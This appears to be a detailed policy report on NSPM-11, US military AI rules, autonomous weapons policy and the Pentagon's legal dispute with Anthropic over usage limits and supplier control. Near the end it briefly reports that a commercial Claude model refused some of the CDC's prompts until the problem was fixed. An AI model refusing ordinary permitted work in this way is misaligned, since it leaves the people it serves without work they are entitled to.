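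Anthropic wants the government to have more formal power. It complied with the order even though it thought the order mistaken, and its statement on the night of June 12 repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted Congress to set up the process by statute and make it "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. He wanted outside experts to assess the models, and protection against political favouritism.

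After the models returned, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities that existing tools do not, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do what the bypass made possible, so it would score low on at least the first criterion. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and has an interest in that result. Still, if officials and developers had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they would have had more definite criteria to argue over in June.

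Commerce could partly meet both companies' wishes without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department could identify the technical features that worry it, then publish a control that applies to every model with those features. Developers would then know in advance what might trigger a restriction, though the doubts about treating remote access as an export would remain. Kessler told the House committee that he expects more rules on frontier releases. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement, he answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

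## What does NSPM-11 tell military and intelligence agencies to do?

NSPM-11 tells the military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the newest commercial AI models quickly, and to rewrite the rules on how staff may use them. Trump cancelled the Biden-era rules on the day he signed the memorandum and gave officials 90 days to write new ones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has drawn the most attention. An update to the directive was due on September 3, 2026, but none had appeared publicly by early December.

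### The four pillars

The policy section of the memorandum has four parts, which the White House calls pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under adoption, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. The memorandum does not define an unnecessary barrier. A duplicate form would surely count, but an official who wants to deploy quickly might also count a safety review.

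Adaptation means that agencies should normally take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and adjust it to the task. They may build their own systems where a commercial product would be insecure or unsuitable, and should share those systems with other agencies where possible.

Assurance is the safety pillar. It requires AI systems to have four qualities, which the memorandum defines separately. Suppose the Army buys software that recognises enemy vehicles in drone footage:

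- It is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, such as the desert daylight it was built for.
- It is robust if it still performs acceptably in other conditions, such as snow.
- It is steerable if the Army can shape its internal behaviour to pursue set objectives, for instance so that it never marks an ambulance as a target.
- It is controllable if the Army can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

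The last definition is weaker than the word's ordinary meaning, because the corrective action could come after the harm. If the Army could not stop the software during a mission but could retrain it afterwards, it might argue that the software was controllable. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are stricter, since they require the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

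Agencies must also test their systems rigorously and ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter one without the government's approval. The second requirement mainly affects suppliers' contracts.

The memorandum's accountability provisions bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level. The memorandum does not assign an outside body to check on them.

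### The deadlines

Eleven of the memorandum's orders have deadlines. Four were due within 90 days, by September 3, and seven within 120 days, by October 3.

| Due | Order | Who is in charge | Does the text provide for publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | No, but the 2023 version is public |
| September 3 | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget | No |
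| September 3 | Issue an annex on sensitive matters | Not named | No, the annex is classified |
| September 3 | Plan how to give all agencies enough computing power | President's science adviser and the Office of Management and Budget | No |
| October 3 | Change buying procedures to bring in new models faster, from several suppliers | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence arms | No |
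| October 3 | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft and attack | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | No |
| October 3 | Start exchanging data and models between agencies | The same four | No |
| October 3 | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | No |
| October 3 | Develop and introduce an AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War | No |
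| October 3 | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and the NSA | Yes, after White House review |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | Where appropriate, after White House review |

The memorandum requires no public progress report, so an agency could miss most of these deadlines without outsiders finding out. The weapons directive is easier to track because the Pentagon has published earlier versions.

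Some of the orders are also easy to satisfy on paper. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the expert reserve by October 3, so holding a planning meeting might be enough to comply. Building the reserve will be much harder. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists slow security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay as obstacles. The computing plan should include secure data centres and a test range for national security uses of AI, but those depend on money from Congress.

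The published memorandum does not require agencies to have a plan for AI failures. The definitions at the end include "AI incident response", meaning how an agency prepares for, detects and recovers from AI failures and attacks, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the public text. An earlier draft may have had an order on the subject, or the classified annex may have been meant to have one.

### What ended with NSM-25

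Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains that it carried out an instruction in Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on returning to office. According to SecurityWeek, NSM-25 also directed national security agencies to expand their use of the most advanced AI systems, while prohibiting certain uses.

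The prohibitions were in a companion document, the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It barred agencies from using AI for some purposes and required extra precautions for others, which it called "high-impact". NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

| Biden-era rule | What NSPM-11 has in its place |
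|---|---|
| No profiling, targeting or tracking of people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | A ban on censorship and on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| No removal of humans from actions critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing in the public text |
| No inferring of a person's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone | Nothing specific |
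| Extra precautions for high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action | A new governance policy, with its contents left to officials |
| Minimum practices, including risk assessments, monitoring and training | Test methods, a training curriculum and a risk strategy |
| A yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | Unspecified "reporting requirements" in the new governance policy |
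| Military use in line with a 2023 international declaration on responsible military AI | Nothing in the public text |

The privacy group EPIC objects most strongly to this loss. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little information on how, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. This is true of the public text. Trump also ended the old rules immediately, although their replacement was not due for three months.

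But EPIC doesn't mention that NSPM-11 also orders a replacement. Officials are supposed to keep the new governance policy as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the Trump administration's 2025 guidance for civilian agencies. That guidance has its own category of high-impact AI and its own minimum practices, so much of the Biden-era structure could return under another name. The prohibitions are less likely to return, because NSPM-11 doesn't call for a list of forbidden uses.

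The loss may also have been less abrupt in practice. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance comes out. Until they do, internal rules they wrote under Biden may still apply.

### Speed and caution

The White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. Its fact sheet gives no example of either. The Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies a month before NSPM-11, so even if NSM-25 encouraged dependence on one supplier, it did not prevent the Pentagon from ending that dependence.

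Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote separate assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". He notes that the memorandum keeps commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, which experts from both parties have wanted for years. The Biden framework also called for a responsible human chain of command.

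*Speed Over Caution* argues that the government has moved from putting governance first to putting adoption first. It notes that the memorandum keeps the language on human accountability but drops several layers of pre-deployment review. It also argues that the memorandum treats speed and safety as goals agencies can pursue together, although in the past more of one has usually meant less of the other.

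The schedule partly supports both views. The governance policy was due a month before the faster buying procedures. But the test methods and the risk strategy were due on the same day as the buying procedures, and no clause requires agencies to wait for either before adopting a new model, even if those documents are late.

Klare sees caution in the memorandum partly because it demands rigorous testing. That reading is fair compared with Trump's earlier AI directives, but Biden's policy also called for testing. Nguyen observes that Biden sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing, while Trump wants national security agencies to build their own test methods and facilities.

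Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports stricter AI rules and later criticised the secrecy of the August framework, also welcomed the memorandum's updates to military AI policy and its plans to hire technical talent (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

Horowitz mainly doubts the people who will carry out the policy. It relies on commanders and agency heads to police themselves, which works only if they respect the limits that Congress and the courts set, and he writes that this White House has acted as though executive power has no constraints. Better drafting of the new policies would not resolve this concern.

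### What the weapons directive already required

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and selects which vehicles to hit is autonomous.

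The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several more specific rules support this:

- The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions.
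- Trained operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing, and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.
- Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them.

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first stage and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. A weapon must go through both stages again if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment put it outside the earlier approval. This could become a heavy burden for weapons that run on commercial AI, because developers replace their models every few months.

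Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target objects and not people. A typical example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Weapons that attack equipment by non-lethal, non-physical means are also exempt. The directive does not apply at all to mines or autonomous cyber capabilities.

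High-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The clinic found little transparency about the process and wrote that the Pentagon appeared never to have used the review. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

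Officials sometimes misdescribe the directive. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. The directive does not require this, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz was in charge of updating the directive in 2022, so he has a stake in defending it, but the text supports his claim. Under the 2023 version, a commander could lawfully send out an approved weapon that picks its own targets, as long as the commander used appropriate judgment in deciding to send it.

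### What Trump told the Secretary of War to change

Trump's one-sentence instruction requires the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and in ways that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit the four pillars.

The sentence does not direct Hegseth to loosen or tighten anything. It refers to the chain of command but not to human judgment over the use of force, which is the core of the current directive. If a general properly orders the use of a weapon, the order respects the chain of command even if nobody then looks at any of the weapon's targets. Hegseth could therefore drop the human-judgment rule without contradicting the memorandum, though nothing in it calls for that.

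Predictions differ widely because so little is known about the update. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that it could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. *Speed Over Caution* expected it to relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. That forecast is wrong about the current directive, which does not require a human in the loop for lethal weapons and already exempts some non-lethal weapons from senior review.

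Horowitz was calmer. He wrote that the Pentagon was already expected to update the directive, and that a clearer text could help because the public now closely studies a document meant for internal use. He also told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego thought 90 days was too short. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops or civilians. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked for answers by June 26, and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

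Analysts also disagree about which systems the directive should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They want the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) agrees that the definitions need an update but thinks the existing ones are a sound basis for it.

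The CSIS proposal would close a gap, but it would not cover the targeting software that has caused the most concern so far. Programs such as the Pentagon's Maven system recommend targets and a person then approves the strike, so these programs would fall outside even the wider definition. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who has a few seconds to judge each target may approve nearly all of them. The Pentagon would therefore need rules about how much time and information the person must have, as well as whether a person takes part.

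The update is probably late. Hegseth may have issued it on time without publishing it, but the Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release. If it is late, the 2023 rules still apply, including the one on human judgment, which should reassure critics who feared a hasty rewrite.

The Pentagon is expanding its autonomous forces without waiting for new rules. According to *Defining Autonomy*, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office for buying and combining drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the administration requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The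 milestones Vincent lists include choosing a commander and creating career paths in robotics, but not issuing a new weapons directive.

Congress may set some of the rules itself. By July, a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. This would restore much of a prohibition that ended when the Biden framework did. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, and would require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

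The bill does not explain what counts as appropriate judgment, so it would write the directive's vaguest phrase into law. The requirement would still be harder to undo, because Hegseth can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The argument for leaving the matter to the Pentagon is that laws change slowly. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months.

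### Does the surveillance clause add anything?

The ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" is the memorandum's most prominent promise on civil liberties. *Speed Over Caution* counts it among the clearest such commitments in any American AI policy. A sceptic might call the promise empty because unlawful surveillance is already prohibited.

The sceptic is right that the memorandum's use of the word "unlawful" does not change the existing legal limits. If a statute or the Constitution forbids an agency to read someone's messages, the agency may not read them, with or without AI.

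The word "unauthorized" broadens the clause slightly. It would cover an analyst who used an AI tool to look up a former partner, which might break an internal rule even where no law clearly applied. But because the executive branch decides what to authorise, the word restrains employees who act on their own more than an agency whose leaders have approved a programme. The White House left the word out of its own summary, where it promises only that agencies will not conduct "unlawful surveillance against the American people".

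The clause covers developing AI as well as using it, so an agency may not build a tool for unlawful surveillance even if nobody ever uses it. This goes somewhat further than most surveillance law, which mainly governs how agencies collect and use information.

The clause does not cover surveillance that is lawful but intrusive. Suppose an agency buys location data on millions of Americans from a commercial broker. Its analysts could study only a small part of the data without AI, but with a frontier model they might follow the daily movements of everyone in it. NSPM-11 allows this if existing law allows both the purchase and the analysis.

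This was also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026. Nguyen recounts that Anthropic wanted its contract to bar domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". The memorandum sets the limit the Pentagon wanted. Nguyen asks whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Under NSPM-11, agencies will normally decide first, often in secret, and a court will consider the question only if someone learns of the surveillance and can sue.

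The Biden framework was better on this point, but by less than its defenders suggest. Some of its prohibitions also covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech. Others added new limits, such as the ban on inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, which applied whether or not a law forbade the practice and which an official could apply without a legal opinion.

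EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens". The memorandum tells agencies to follow laws that protect the privacy of citizens, but constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens living in the United States. The wording cannot take those protections away, and the surveillance ban is not limited to citizens. But an official who reads only the memorandum could wrongly conclude that a permanent resident has no protection.

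Enforcement is the weakest part of the memorandum's civil-liberties promises. *Speed Over Caution* notes that the memorandum creates no oversight body or reporting duty for them and leaves enforcement entirely to commanders and agency heads. The governance policy due in September must contain some reporting requirements and could include such a duty, but Trump did not specify that the requirements cover surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to write the surveillance ban into law and fund independent evaluation. The Senate's defence bill would do part of this by forbidding the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

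## What terms does NSPM-11 set for AI companies?

NSPM-11 sets two main terms for companies that supply AI to military and intelligence agencies. Without the government's approval, a company must not be able to switch off or change a system that the agencies depend on. A company can also lose its contracts if it repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. Most experts see these terms as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over two uses of the company's Claude models and was still in court in late 2026. The memorandum also offers to help companies protect their models from theft.

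### Control of a system after the sale

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that staff depend on for their missions, or to prevent its use. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

The clause covers what a company could do, even if it never does it. Suppose a developer can remotely shut down a targeting tool the Army uses but promises in the contract not to. The developer would still have the capability, so a strict reading of the clause would require the Army to run the tool on computers that the developer cannot reach.

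NSPM-11 is less clear about when the government can give permission. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follow "materially modify", so they may apply only to changes. In that case, no company could hold the power to disable a system, even if an agency wanted it to. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), allows disabling and degrading too, with "prior approval". The fact sheet's reading makes more sense, because an agency may want the developer to be able to shut down a malfunctioning system.

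The memorandum does not define "materially" or "depend on". Software that picks out targets surely counts as something soldiers depend on, but a chatbot that drafts newsletters probably does not.

### Ending contracts, and the exceptions

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's four pillars. The rule also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so a defence firm that builds another company's model into its product could lose a contract because of that company's conduct.

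The wording suggests that one disagreement is not enough. But officials decide what counts as a pattern, and the memorandum gives the company no right to a warning or a hearing. It also does not specify whether conduct before June 2026 counts.

Agencies can end the contracts "for default or for convenience". Under ordinary procurement rules, the government can end almost any contract for convenience without showing that the company did anything wrong, and it normally pays for the work done. Ending a contract for default requires a breach, and the company may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. The company would normally have to have broken a clause in the contract itself, because a presidential memorandum is not part of the contract.

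For this reason, procurement specialists were waiting for the contracts. "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the effect depends on what officials write. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* still describes the provision as unusually consequential because it turns broad policy language into a potentially serious remedy.

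Agency heads may also set up a waiver process for relationships that national security requires. A waiver can last up to a year, and the White House text names these possible grounds:

- operational imperatives;
- arrangements for testing and evaluation;
- sharing intelligence about threats;
- other mission-critical applications.

The last ground is broad enough to cover almost any important use. The main restraint is that the agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the national security adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days. The memorandum does not mention renewal, so it is unclear whether an agency could grant a second waiver when the first expires.

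### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

NSPM-11 doesn't name any company. But Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute. Tillipman thought it had less to do with Anthropic's lawsuits than with the government's wider dependence on single suppliers.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal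 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

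Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

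Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic did not, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on production for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

### The action against the company

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

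Within days, civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs ended or suspended their use of Claude. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3 under two procurement laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But on March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement.

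The government also kept working with Anthropic in other areas. In April, White House officials talked with Amodei about collaborating on Mythos. Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the laws. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court management of the military's AI supply during a war.

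The final rulings were split too.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
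| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning to the company | Anthropic had a right to be heard first | The Pentagon could act first because of the urgency |

The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, regardless of why.

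Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, as neighbouring words in the law such as "sabotage" show, and that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract is neither deceptive nor subversive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about free speech and about whether the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic before acting, perhaps partly because they were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin also considered the public announcements by Trump and Hegseth, including the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond dropping a supplier.

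On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Judge Lin set aside the other designation.

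### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know beforehand that it will be available for every lawful order. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits.

Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the February announcements, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company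 did not object to that use of Claude.

Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a related point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

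Anthropic's best argument is that it acted as an honest supplier should. It put its limits in the contract, explained them and offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. It also had no means of sabotage, because once a Claude model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

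The Pentagon's conduct also helps Anthropic. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implies that the company is essential, and it continued contract talks after the designation. Both actions are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic is a danger.

The evidence clearly favours Anthropic on the narrow question of a hidden off switch. The D.C. Circuit made a better point when it noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". But this is true of every developer, so it is a better reason to test models carefully and keep a choice of suppliers than to exclude one company.

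The planning argument is harder for Anthropic to answer, because a general cannot be sure how a company will interpret "mass surveillance" in an emergency. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

### Usage policies, updates and refusals

Most AI companies have a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do. On a plain reading, section 2(c) does not prohibit such a policy, because a customer's promise gives the supplier no power to stop the software. Anthropic's policy for the military relied on this kind of promise, since the company could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did. But a supplier may reserve the right to end its service if a customer breaks the policy, and an agency could treat that right as a capability to prevent use.

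Breaking Defense and the law firm Crowell & Moring write that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their AI. This is an inference, because the public text does not require suppliers to accept every lawful use. That requirement comes from Hegseth's January instruction, which covers only the Pentagon. Pentagon officials may still apply the memorandum as the two describe.

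Section 2(c) would most affect hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls and which the developer can normally update at any time. If a developer discovered that a certain prompt makes its model reveal confidential files, it would want to add a filter within hours. But a filter that blocks some requests is probably a material change and would need approval. The contract could solve this by approving urgent security fixes in advance. It would also have to cover the retirement of old models, because an agency can't use a hosted model after the developer withdraws it.

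A fixed copy on government servers avoids these problems but goes out of date. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to give staff the most advanced models without delay, so officials would have to test and approve replacements quickly and often.

Section 2(c) does not mention refusals by the model itself, and they are the least certain case. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An agency could argue that a trained refusal degrades the system. The developer could answer that the refusal was already there when the agency tested and accepted the model, so nobody has disabled or changed anything.

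The agency would probably do better to rely on the requirement that AI be steerable, because a model that declines a lawful task is not pursuing the objective the agency set. The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned a different law, but it could also help the agency because the majority treated training as a way of manipulating what Claude does. CCIA fears that this approach turns open, ordinary licence terms into a security risk.

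| Reading of NSPM-11 | How certain it is |
|---|---|
| Agencies must end contracts in which an offending company is a subcontractor | Stated in the text, as far as the law permits |
| One disagreement is enough to end a contract | Unlikely, since the text requires a repeated pattern |
| Suppliers must accept any lawful use | Inference by Breaking Defense and Crowell & Moring |
| Agencies will turn all four pillars into contract terms | Prediction by Crowell & Moring; the text mentions contract clauses only for supplier control |
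| The terms respond to the Anthropic dispute | Inference, but one that most experts share |

### Security partnerships

Section 4(c) gives companies something in return for working with the government. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies by October 3, through the NSA's AI Security Center. The aim is to protect the most advanced American AI from theft and attack. The partnerships may include:

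- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and computer security at data centres;
- technical support like that which the government gives defence contractors.

The text singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Better server security does little to prevent this, because the rival only needs to query the model like any other customer. The developer has to notice suspicious patterns of use, and an intelligence agency may know who is behind the accounts.

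Staff vetting could help a developer spot an applicant with hidden ties to a foreign intelligence service. But the memorandum does not specify what information government agencies may use, or what someone could do about a mistaken result. These questions matter for companies with many foreign employees.

The partnerships are voluntary, but a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has little choice. Crowell & Moring raise this concern about the memorandum's planned reserve of outside AI experts, asking whether participation could become expected of companies that do business with the Pentagon.

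A company excluded from contracts could still cooperate with the government on security. Section 4(c) does not bar companies in dispute with the government, and the waiver clause expressly allows exceptions for sharing threat intelligence. An agency could therefore stop buying a company's models but still warn it about attempts to steal them.

### Several suppliers

NSPM-11's preference for buying from several companies also limits the power of any one supplier. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, Nguyen describes this as a hedge for a government that cannot build frontier models itself. If one company withdraws, staff can switch to another.

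The policy somewhat weakens the Pentagon's case for strict control over suppliers, because a company has less power to disrupt a mission if a replacement is ready. The military would still have to test the replacement and train staff to use it before an emergency, because different models fail in different ways.

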